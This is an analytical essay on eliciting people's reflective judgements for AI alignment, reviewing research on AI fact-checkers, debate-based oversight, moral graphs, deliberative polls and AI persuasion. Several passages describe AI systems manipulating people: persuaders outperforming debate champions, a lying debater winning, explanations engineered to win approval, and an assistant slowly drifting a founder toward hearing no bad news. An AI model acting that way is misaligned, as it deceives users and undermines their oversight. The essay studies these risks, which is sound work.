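Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that reached it as the system's confidence.

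The AI fact-checker was more accurate than people overall, but not on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. It was right on 60.5% of those, while a majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%. So Jain and colleagues had people judge these sentences and the AI judge the rest.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person without help | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people without help | 80.6% |
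| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI where confident, otherwise a majority of people without help | 89.3% |
| AI where confident, otherwise a majority of people with help | 91.3% |

The last two gains may be slightly overestimated. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, and some of the people who got help had already practised the task in earlier rounds.

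Jain and colleagues found that only one kind of help made individuals significantly more accurate on the 280 difficult sentences. They compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group got no help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. Individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time, while those who saw the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time.

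To see why, Jain and colleagues separated the sentences the AI had judged correctly from those it had misjudged. Where the AI was right, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, the quotations didn't lower accuracy (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better where the AI was right, at about 85%, but significantly worse than people without help where it was wrong. This *over-reliance* on the AI cancelled out the benefit. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning. People who saw two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts didn't over-rely on the AI, but they weren't more accurate either. They had twice as much to read as any other group and may have skipped most of it.

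A developer who wants the founder's own judgement could therefore show her the sums and the failure rates for similar shops without recommending a rating. He still decides which figures she sees, but she has to draw her own conclusions from them.

However, the benefit didn't last as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, the accuracy of individuals working without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, now made people less accurate overall. They had learned through practice much of what the assistant had been supplying. Few raters would object to this improvement, though Jain and colleagues didn't ask them.

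### Debate as a shortcut to reflection

Quotations help when the answer is on a web page. Many judgements depend instead on weighing arguments, and a person might need to hear a lot of them before her view settled. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* presents debate as a way to reach a settled view sooner. Two AI systems propose different answers to a question and take turns to argue. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, much as they train systems to play Go. The hope is that the best way to win is to give true and useful answers.

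Irving and Askell illustrate this with an assistant that helps a user choose a holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The first has no further reply, so Bali wins. In another version, the first system objects that Bali is far too hot. The second replies that the user would rather be too hot than too cold. The first points out that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and the second replies that it is January.

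The judge hears only one of the possible exchanges, but it is meant to stand in for all of them. If the system arguing for Alaska can predict which objections would succeed, it will raise the one with the best chance. If that objection fails, she has reason to think the others would have failed too. Debate approximates reflective equilibrium because a few lines can bring her to the view she would hold after hearing every argument. This works only if the systems are good at predicting how arguments will turn out and are fairly evenly matched. If neither system raises Bali's rainy season, for example, she may not consider it.

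Debate also depends on the judge. Irving and Askell suggest that it acts as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out her bias could reach unbiased answers, and could follow arguments she would never have thought of. A judge who accepts whatever supports her bias would reward systems for supporting it, so training would make them better at doing so. Debate might therefore improve people's judgements only if their ability is above some threshold, and make them worse otherwise. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and add that the threshold could differ a lot between questions.

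In one of the researchers' informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the expert who was lying. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert hadn't noticed. The founder could make the same kind of mistake if she took "the plan loses money on every sale" to mean that it would lose money only at first. In a second debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

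### Do stronger judges gain more?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent experiment on debate with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people, divided among five conditions, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in some form of discussion, and chose again. In each condition, about half the people began with a false belief about the topic in general, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words.

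People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards (p = 0.028). In a comparison condition, a single copy of Claude argued for one answer, whether or not it was true, and accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The improvement is encouraging but modest. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so the debate could have raised the average just by leaving people confused and guessing. Another group read the same kind of debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might be asked about a crash in 2000. This group was right 58.4% of the time, which Carro and colleagues couldn't distinguish from guessing. If that figure is accurate, the debate changed people's wider beliefs as well as one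 answer, but the result is too uncertain to show this.

People's confidence helped identify which judgements to trust. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements that people were at least 75% sure of after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0% in the combined sample. The accuracy of several people's combined votes, weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

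Carro and colleagues didn't measure how good each person was at judging arguments, so they couldn't compare strong human judges with weak ones. They did run the same debates with AI judges of varying ability.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
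| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The AI judges' results loosely fit the conjecture, since the smallest model did much worse after reading a debate and one of the newer ones did better. If a strong judge is one who already knows the answers, people don't fit the pattern, because they knew the least and gained the most. But Irving and Askell meant the ability to follow an argument and change one's mind, and someone can be very good at that without knowing anything about supersonic aircraft.

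Some of the models did show amplification. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true belief about the topic, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4%. When they instructed it to hold a false one, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when instructed to hold the false belief. An instruction to believe something may not work like a belief, though, because a model that sticks to it may only be obeying.

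*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19 and found that debate helped those with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics, although it also reduced sceptics' overconfidence. The mainstream group's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard a single adviser. Their larger gain from debate looks a bit like amplification, but holding a mainstream belief about COVID-19 isn't the same as being skilled at judging debates.

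Two studies that used only AI judges suggest that the conjecture needs refining. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticise it, while a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. The number of problems the judge could solve alone didn't predict where the critic would help. For criticism to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One round of criticism worked as well as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition is close to what Irving and Askell meant by a good judge.

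In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of competing. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% better with debate. So a judge who struggles with debate may still benefit from a different kind of help.

All these experiments used questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tried debate on subjective questions, with a language model as the judge, and could not measure whether the judgements got better. The same problem would arise if a debate convinced the founder that she would rather have bad news bluntly. The developer would have no answer key to check this against and would have to rely on her own word.

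### Finding the value behind a slogan

Before asking the founder which reply is better, a developer could help her work out what she cares about. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed a process for this called *moral graph elicitation*. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may look for a place that is open and also quiet enough for a close conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she values.

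Participants began by choosing one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot:

- A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
- A parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework.
- Someone asks which weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider when it replies. If a participant answered with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when she had lived by the value, or about someone she admired for it and what that person would pay attention to. It used her answers to draft a *values card*, with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to when choosing. She could edit the card until she was satisfied. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

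The lists separate values that go by the same name. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all be called honesty. One is about matching claims to the evidence, another about phrasing things so the listener can't misunderstand them, and the third about saying only what feels true to oneself.

This interview is meant to unpack phrases like the founder's "hard truths". Suppose GPT-4 asks when a hard truth last helped her, and she remembers a teacher who told her, a week before a deadline, which part of her essay didn't work. Her card might be called "Warnings in time" and list "mistakes I can still fix" and "reasons I can check for myself". A developer can judge a reply against this card much more easily than against "hard truths". The card also suggests that she cares more about when she hears bad news than about how bluntly the assistant puts it.

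### From cards to a graph

Klingefjord and colleagues then had to decide which values to follow when people's cards differ. They wanted the result to reflect what people learn as they get older and face new situations, so they compared values by how wise they are instead of counting how many people held each one. They call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else that matters.

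Participants compared values by reading short stories that GPT-4 wrote about a fictional person who moves from one card to another and explains why. Each participant read three stories and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow from the first card to the second and labelled it with the context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The cards and arrows make up the *moral graph*.

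To find the leading value in each context, they used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other cards that score highly. Suppose people who discuss business advice produce four cards, with arrows from "Encouragement" to "Plain facts", from "Good cheer" to "Plain facts", and from "Plain facts" to "Warnings in time". Every card gets a basic score of 0.15 and passes on 85% of its total along its arrow, which are the customary settings. Then

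Encouragement = Good cheer = 0.15

Plain facts = 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) ≈ 0.41

Warnings in time = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.41 ≈ 0.49.

"Warnings in time" ranks first with one arrow, although "Plain facts" has two. PageRank counts the people who preferred plain facts to encouragement as indirect supporters of whatever is judged wiser than plain facts. But they may never have compared encouragement with warnings. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume such comparisons carry over. They found some support for this over a single step and say that longer chains need more research.

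They tried the process with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes. The process produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which each value was judged wiser than the next. In the survey afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented. When participants saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% agreed that their card's position was fair. People whose first message sounded ideological were just as likely as the rest to say that their card expressed what they cared about.

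On the abortion question, the process also seems to have given weight to relevant experience without anyone defining who counted as an expert. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more answers came in, the card rose to the top of the PageRank ranking, while a simple vote count would have moved it down slightly.

The approval figures are high, but the stories make them hard to interpret. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants heard only the case in favour. Klingefjord and colleagues say that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. A developer could test this by giving half of the participants a story in which someone makes the opposite change. If most readers of each version say that the person became wiser, the arrow's direction depends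 on which story people read. The lack of loops doesn't resolve this, because loops are unlikely with only 100 arrows among 85 cards. Each arrow also received at most 15 answers on average, since 500 people read three stories each.

Agreeing that a card's position is fair is also weaker than endorsing the card. The founder's brother, who wants only encouragement, might accept that most people consider "Warnings in time" wiser and reached this view fairly, but still want the assistant to encourage him. A developer who trained on the leading value would then be following the group's idealised judgement instead of the brother's. That may well be right for a chatbot's default behaviour, which has to be the same for everybody at first. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on their graph, so nobody in the study had seen the replies such a model would give.

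### A model that asks questions back

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that keeps people's judgements separate by giving each user a personal reward model. The system questions a user and then predicts that user's judgements.

In the first study, 21 people watched simulated agents pick apples and collect rubbish in a small grid of orchards, and decided whether one of the agents was behaving respectfully. The dialogue went as follows:

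1. The system showed a few clips, chosen to be as different as possible, and the person judged each one and explained why.
2. A language model (GPT-3.5) guessed which features of the clips she was relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. It also suggested others that she might consider.
3. She said whether these mattered to her and why. If her view had changed, she could go back and judge the clips again.
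4. The system picked the clip it was least sure about and asked her to judge and explain that one too.

To choose the clip in the last step, the system calculates

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|.

If the language model gives "respectful" a 55% chance and "disrespectful" 45%, its uncertainty is 0.9. If the chances are 95% and 5%, its uncertainty is only 0.1, and it has little to gain by asking. Finally, the model reads the whole conversation and predicts how the person would judge new clips.

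The comparison system also used a person's judgements and explanations of selected clips, but left out the questions and suggestions. In the first study, the predictions were right 68% of the time with the dialogue and 59% without it, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second study, nine people made choices for a self-driving car that couldn't avoid harming someone. The predictions were right 65% of the time with the dialogue and 53% without it, though with so few people the true difference could be from 4 to 27 percentage points.

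Dialogue looks less impressive when compared with ordinary labels. Blair and colleagues also trained a small neural network on 30 of each person's own labels. The network was right 59% of the time in the first study, worse than the dialogue, but 79% of the time in the second. The dialogue in the second study took about 18 minutes on average, while 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes at the pace people worked. So when people's judgements follow a fairly regular pattern, a developer may learn more by asking for more labels than by discussing a few.

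Several participants in the first study said that the system's suggestions during the dialogue had led them to revise their idea of respect, and seven of the 21 went back to judge the clips again. Participants labelled the test clips straight after the dialogue, while it was fresh in their minds, which gives the dialogue an advantage in the comparison. If GPT-3.5 had persuaded someone that respectful agents collect rubbish before they pick apples, her labels would reflect that, and a model given the conversation would predict them well. The same would happen if the conversation had helped her express a view she already held. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would need to have another group label the clips without any dialogue, and to ask those who had changed their minds whether they were glad they had.

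An earlier account of the system, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), adds that nobody had trained an agent on these reward models. Participants had therefore approved a description of respect, or at most some examples of it. They might have reconsidered after watching an agent follow their description exactly.

### Does approval last?

People who have just spent 15 minutes working out their values with a friendly chatbot may well approve of the result out of politeness or because they put effort into it. Their approval would be better evidence that they stand by the result if they gave it again later, when they had forgotten most of the conversation.

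None of these studies reports such a check. Carro and colleagues asked for new judgements directly after the debate or discussion. Blair and colleagues interviewed people after they finished labelling. Klingefjord and colleagues surveyed people after they took part, but describe no later survey. Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters and found that they had become more accurate, but didn't ask whether anyone stood by their earlier ratings.

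There is better evidence that skills last. Irving and Askell cite research in which brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one to two years later. They hoped that similar training might produce "superjudges" of debates. If the founder learned to read a set of accounts, she could probably still do it a year later. She might not still want bad news bluntly, since that depends on her tastes as well as her skills.

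A follow-up study wouldn't be hard to design. A developer could have two groups of shop owners judge the same replies, one with help and one without. A month later, both groups would judge the replies again without seeing their earlier answers. Suppose 30% of the owners without help choose the candid reply both times. If 60% of those who got help choose it on the day and 45% choose it a month later, half of the change has lasted.

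The developer would still have to find out why the other half went back to the flattering reply. One owner might say that the debate had talked her into something she never really believed. In that case, her judgement on the day was not her idealised judgement, however sincerely she approved of it. Another might say that she still thinks candour is better for her, and picked flattery the second time because she was tired. In her case, the later answer needs correcting. So the developer has to show each owner both of her answers and ask which one she stands by. He shouldn't tell her which came first or which she gave with help, because people often defend a choice simply because they believe they made it, as some of Wu's participants did with choices that weren't theirs. If she stands by the answer she gave with help, he has ruled out a passing mood, but she may still be under the influence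 of a persuasive AI a month later.

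## Does reflection lead to one answer, and who steers it?

If the founder still wants blunt advice a month after an AI debate, any careful reflection might have led her to that view, or perhaps only this debate would have. To find out, a developer has to know what she would think if she had reflected in a different way. If he is training one assistant for many people, he also has to know whether their views converge as they reflect. An assistant that helps people reflect has a good deal of influence over what they read and hear, so he has to know how far it could push them towards a conclusion someone else has picked.

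Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The founder might reach the same view every time she reflects, and her brother might too, but they could still disagree. Or everyone might agree only because the same system had talked to them all.

### The same person by another route

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers read hypothetical cases affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. Moral philosophers ought to be less susceptible to such effects, since they reflect for a living. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce the effect in a study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

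In each case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can save them, but one other person will die. In Switch, he diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, he shoves a hiker wearing a heavy backpack in front of it. In Drop, he pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

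People who read Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, on the good side of the midpoint, while those who read it second rated it 4.2, on the bad side. The average rating for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 24% of people gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the first case (a median of 98 seconds, against 49), and fewer of them rated their two cases the same (39%, against 54%). But the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. The effect was not detectably smaller for philosophers than for other academics, or for philosophers who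 said they had expertise or a stable opinion on these problems.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved.

It is less clear whether the order of cases also affects people's principles. In the 2012 study, it changed philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The later study did not replicate this. If order does affect principles, that would be a problem for reflective equilibrium, because when a person adjusts her principles to fit her judgements, both would be influenced by the order in which she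 happened to consider the cases.

A minute or two is a short time to reflect, and each participant saw the cases in only one order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that some experts are too well prepared to be swayed by the order, though they found no evidence of this. With a week to think, the founder could go through her cases in both orders and notice that her verdict changes. The experiment doesn't show which order gives the clearer view, so she would have to decide that herself.

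It does give the developer a reason to vary the order. If he shows every rater Switch first, he will record approval where the opposite order would have produced mild disapproval. If he randomises the order and averages the ratings, he gets 3.7, which looks like faint approval and hides the instability. He would do better to keep the figures for the two orders separate.

### Do different people come together?

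Deliberative polls offer some of the best evidence on whether people agree more after they reflect. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered voters, chosen to represent the country, to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Advisers with opposing views checked the briefing materials. Participants discussed the materials in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

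Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of the proposals. The table shows the average ratings for five of these, before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Require zero-emission vehicles | 6.9 → 6.1 | 3.3 → 3.2 | 3.7 → 2.9 |
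| Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.1 → 3.3 |

The gap between the parties shrank on refugees because both moved in the same direction and Republicans moved further. On vehicles it shrank because Democrats did nearly all the moving. On the last two proposals the gap grew slightly, but the increases are not statistically significant. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report that the parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals. The control group hardly changed, so the weekend, rather than the news, probably caused the shifts. Participants moved to the right on economic questions, so the weekend didn't simply push people to the left.

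This is a substantial reduction in disagreement, but the parties did not converge on one answer. After three days of deliberation under good conditions, they were still about five points apart on the Green New Deal. Averages can also hide shifts in opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change in deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, and warns that the usual measures of polarisation may miss how opinions are rearranged.

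Agreement also doesn't show that people found the view that reflection leads to, because everyone in Dallas read the same briefing and heard the same experts. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, discuss claims that the social side of group discussion makes attitudes more alike. The Dallas poll guarded against this by using confidential questionnaires and no show of hands, but it could not rule out the influence of the materials. To do that, a second team would have to run the weekend again with its own equally balanced briefing and see whether people reached the same views.

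The changes also faded. Fishkin and colleagues combined the answers on immigration into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). It fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. Across all issues, the long-term effect on policy views seems to disappear after adjusting for changes in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much for a public consultation, which needs people's judgement while the arguments are fresh. That seems right for a consultation, but a developer who wants idealised judgements has two candidates, one from the end of the weekend and one from ten months later, after a bitter election campaign had begun. Participants might well say that the campaign had distorted their views and the weekend hadn't, but the developer would have to ask them.

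### How far can an AI push?

The organisers in Dallas worked hard to keep the discussion balanced. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied conversations in which one party was instructed to persuade the other. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or human persuader without being told which it was, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

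The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more. The AI systems also beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. Among people who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

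Forty-three of the debaters then had about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but this didn't make them significantly more persuasive. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at the debaters' length and speed. This cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across conditions that number predicted persuasion very well. Whether the claims were true mattered little. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05).

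The effect extended to small sums of money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

These systems had instructions to persuade, and an assistant that helps the founder reflect would not. The experiments therefore show how such an assistant could affect her views, but not whether it would. They suggest that limiting how much it says at a time would be an easy precaution, though it might still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

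Waiting for the effect to wear off would help only partly. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. But the effects of the balanced weekend in Dallas also faded over ten months, so a developer can't rely on whether a view lasts to tell whether it came from persuasion or reflection.

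### Producing the approval one then cites

Suppose the assistant proposes a change to the founder's ratings, explains it, and asks whether she approves. If she does, the developer counts the change as an improvement by her own standards, even though the explanation may have caused her approval.

How strongly her approval indicates that a change is good depends on how often she also approves bad ones. Suppose half of the proposed changes are good, meaning that she would accept them after careful thought on her own. Without the assistant's explanation, she approves 80% of the good changes and 20% of the others, so her approval raises the probability that a change is good from 50% to 80%. When the assistant explains each change first, she approves 90% of the good changes and 75% of the others, so her approval raises the probability only to about 55%. But she now approves 82.5% of all the changes,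 up from 50%, so a developer who only counted approvals would conclude that the explanations had helped.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If developers reward explanations that end in approval, training will favour whatever wording gets approval, just as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiments became more convincing without becoming much more accurate. People may then defend the result sincerely, as many of Wu's participants defended choices they hadn't made. The developer could measure the problem in the same way as with GPT-4's stories about growing wiser, by having the assistant argue for a change with half of the users and against it with the rest.

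### Small steps that nobody would take at once

A series of approvals can mislead even if each one is well considered. Suppose an assistant scores 10 if it always raises problems first and 0 if it never mentions them. In January the founder's assistant is at 8. It suggests saving bad news for Monday when she can't act on it sooner, and she agrees. The next month it suggests leaving out small problems, and later problems she can't fix and problems she already half knows about. By July it is at 2 and raises a problem only when she asks, which she has more or less stopped doing. She has approved all six steps and is happy with the result, though she would have refused it outright in January.

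Her approval of each step doesn't amount to approval of the whole change, because she judged each step from the position the last one had left her in. Suppose she accepts any change of one point and refuses anything larger. She would refuse a single proposal to go from 8 to 2, but accept six proposals that each moved her one point. Another six could take her back to 8, again with her approval at every step. Whoever chooses the sequence of proposals therefore chooses where she ends up, and her approvals can't show whether 2 or 8 is better.

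But the founder's January judgement shouldn't always take priority. A ten-year-old might refuse most of what she will care about at forty, and the founder might have refused a year with a demanding mentor if she had known how it would change her. It makes sense to ask what she gained or lost along the way. The mentor taught her things she could explain, at least roughly, to her earlier self. The assistant's six steps left her knowing less about her shop, and she approves in July partly because she no longer hears about its problems. Her July judgement should therefore count for less on the point in dispute.

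### Limiting how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how a system may change someone, which they call "meta-preferences". The system should avoid setting the founder's short-term wants against her deeper commitments, and she should endorse the outcome at the end. The system should also keep its influence on her preferences within bounds and avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

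The limit on influence compares the founder with a baseline, such as how her preferences would have developed with no intervention or with a human tutor. Write D₁, D₂ and so on for the distance, at each moment, between the preferences she can be expected to have with the system and those she can be expected to have under the baseline. The system must satisfy

Dₜ ≤ δ at every moment t, and D₁ + D₂ + … ≤ B.

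δ limits how far the founder moves in total, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. The formula compares her with the baseline, not with herself a month earlier. Slow drift requires this kind of limit. If she would have stayed at 8 without the assistant and δ is 3, the process must stop after three steps, at 5.

The total budget, B, works less well, because a lasting change uses some of it up every month. Suppose that in January the assistant teaches her to read her accounts, and her preference for hard truths rises by two points and stays there. A budget of 20 would run out after ten months, even though nothing else had happened. The formula also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. A system equally likely to move her two points up or two points down would leave her expected preference unchanged and use none of the budget. A developer could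 avoid this by averaging the size of the changes instead.

Neither limit distinguishes the mentor's influence from the flatterer's. The rule about factual beliefs does better, since the drift from 8 to 2 leaves the founder with false beliefs about her shop. But it would miss a system that gave her 37 true claims, all supporting the same side. Kanwal and Tran accept that their five constraints reflect moral choices and that others are possible. They add that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone is already on a harmful course, such as addiction.

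They also give the founder fairly little say. A limit a designer picks is the founder's meta-preference only if she agrees to it. She could set one herself, for example that the assistant may talk her into a gentler tone but must never stop warning her about money.

### Acting only where several routes agree

A developer might instead trust a person's judgement only if she reaches it in several different ways. The boxcar cases show how this would work for group averages. The average rating for Push was on the bad side of the midpoint in both orders, so the developer could use that verdict. Switch was rated good on average in one order and bad in the other, so the developer would leave that question open.

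Because the rule requires every route to agree, it settles fewer questions as he adds routes. If each route has an independent 90% chance of leading her to her usual verdict, five routes will all lead to it 59% of the time, and ten routes will do so only 35% of the time. He could accept a large majority instead, but he would have to choose how large.

He also has to choose routes that are unlikely to share the same slant. Five conversations with the same assistant may share one, so their agreement adds little. Talking to an accountant, talking to a failed shopkeeper and spending a quiet week alone make a better test. The routes have to begin early enough too, because if they all start from the founder as he is in July, when he has got used to hearing no bad news, they may all favour flattery because of that shared starting point.

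### Asking the earlier and the later self

Another safeguard is to keep a change only if the founder approves of it both before and after it happens. This would stop both the drift from 8 to 2 and a year of expert flattery, because the founder in January would refuse them.

But she has to judge the change in advance from a description, and if the assistant writes that description, the persuasion just happens earlier. The rule would also block anything whose value she can't yet see, including much of education. Consulting more of her past and future selves makes the rule even stricter. Kanwal and Tran describe a test by Carroll and colleagues that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, but often few other policies would.

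It seems better to ask the earlier founder about the process as well as the result. She can't predict whether she will like what she thinks after a year with the mentor, but she can say whether she is willing to be changed by someone like that. She may well trust a mentor who argues with her and refuse an assistant that developers reward for winning her approval. She could be wrong about either, so she should also be able to look back, say every three months, at what she wanted in January and why, without the assistant explaining it. She only has a real choice if the developer keeps January's settings so that she can return to them.

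## When should a system act on the idealised judgement instead of the stated one?

Suppose the founder is about to sign a lease. Her assistant is 90% sure that, on reflection, she would want to hear how much the shop will lose, and it offers to go through the figures. She says no because she only wants help with an email to the landlord. The assistant could go through the figures anyway or write the email.

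A developer who favours acting on the woman's idealised judgement can point out that she has asked for hard truths before, that she may be refusing out of the craving for comfort she wants to resist, and that a lease is hard to get out of. If she loses her savings, she may well ask why the assistant kept quiet. But she has actually said no, and her idealised judgement is only a prediction. It is her money, and she may know something the assistant doesn't, perhaps that an aunt has promised to cover the losses. Overruling her also does some harm even when the assistant is right, because she can't run her own affairs if it decides which of her instructions to follow.

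### How much a refusal should count

Her refusal is also evidence about what she would want on reflection. Suppose 30% of people who would want the figures on reflection refuse them at first, compared with 90% of those who wouldn't. Her refusal then lowers the odds that she would want them from 9:1 to 3:1, and the assistant's confidence from 90% to 75%. The assistant tells her in one sentence that the plan loses money on every sale, and asks again. Suppose that, among people who refused the first time, 10% of those who would want the figures on reflection refuse again, compared with 80% of those who wouldn't. If she refuses again, the odds fall to 3:8 and the assistant's confidence to 27%.

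A system that is too confident in its model of her could ignore both refusals. If it attributes every refusal to her craving for comfort, it will expect her to refuse whether or not she would want the figures on reflection. Its confidence that she would want them then stays at 90% however often she refuses, and she can no longer correct its model of her. A developer can test for this by having the system leave people alone when they refuse, then asking them a month later whether they are glad it did. If most of them are, although the system was 90% confident they would have wanted the figures, it is failing to learn from their refusals.

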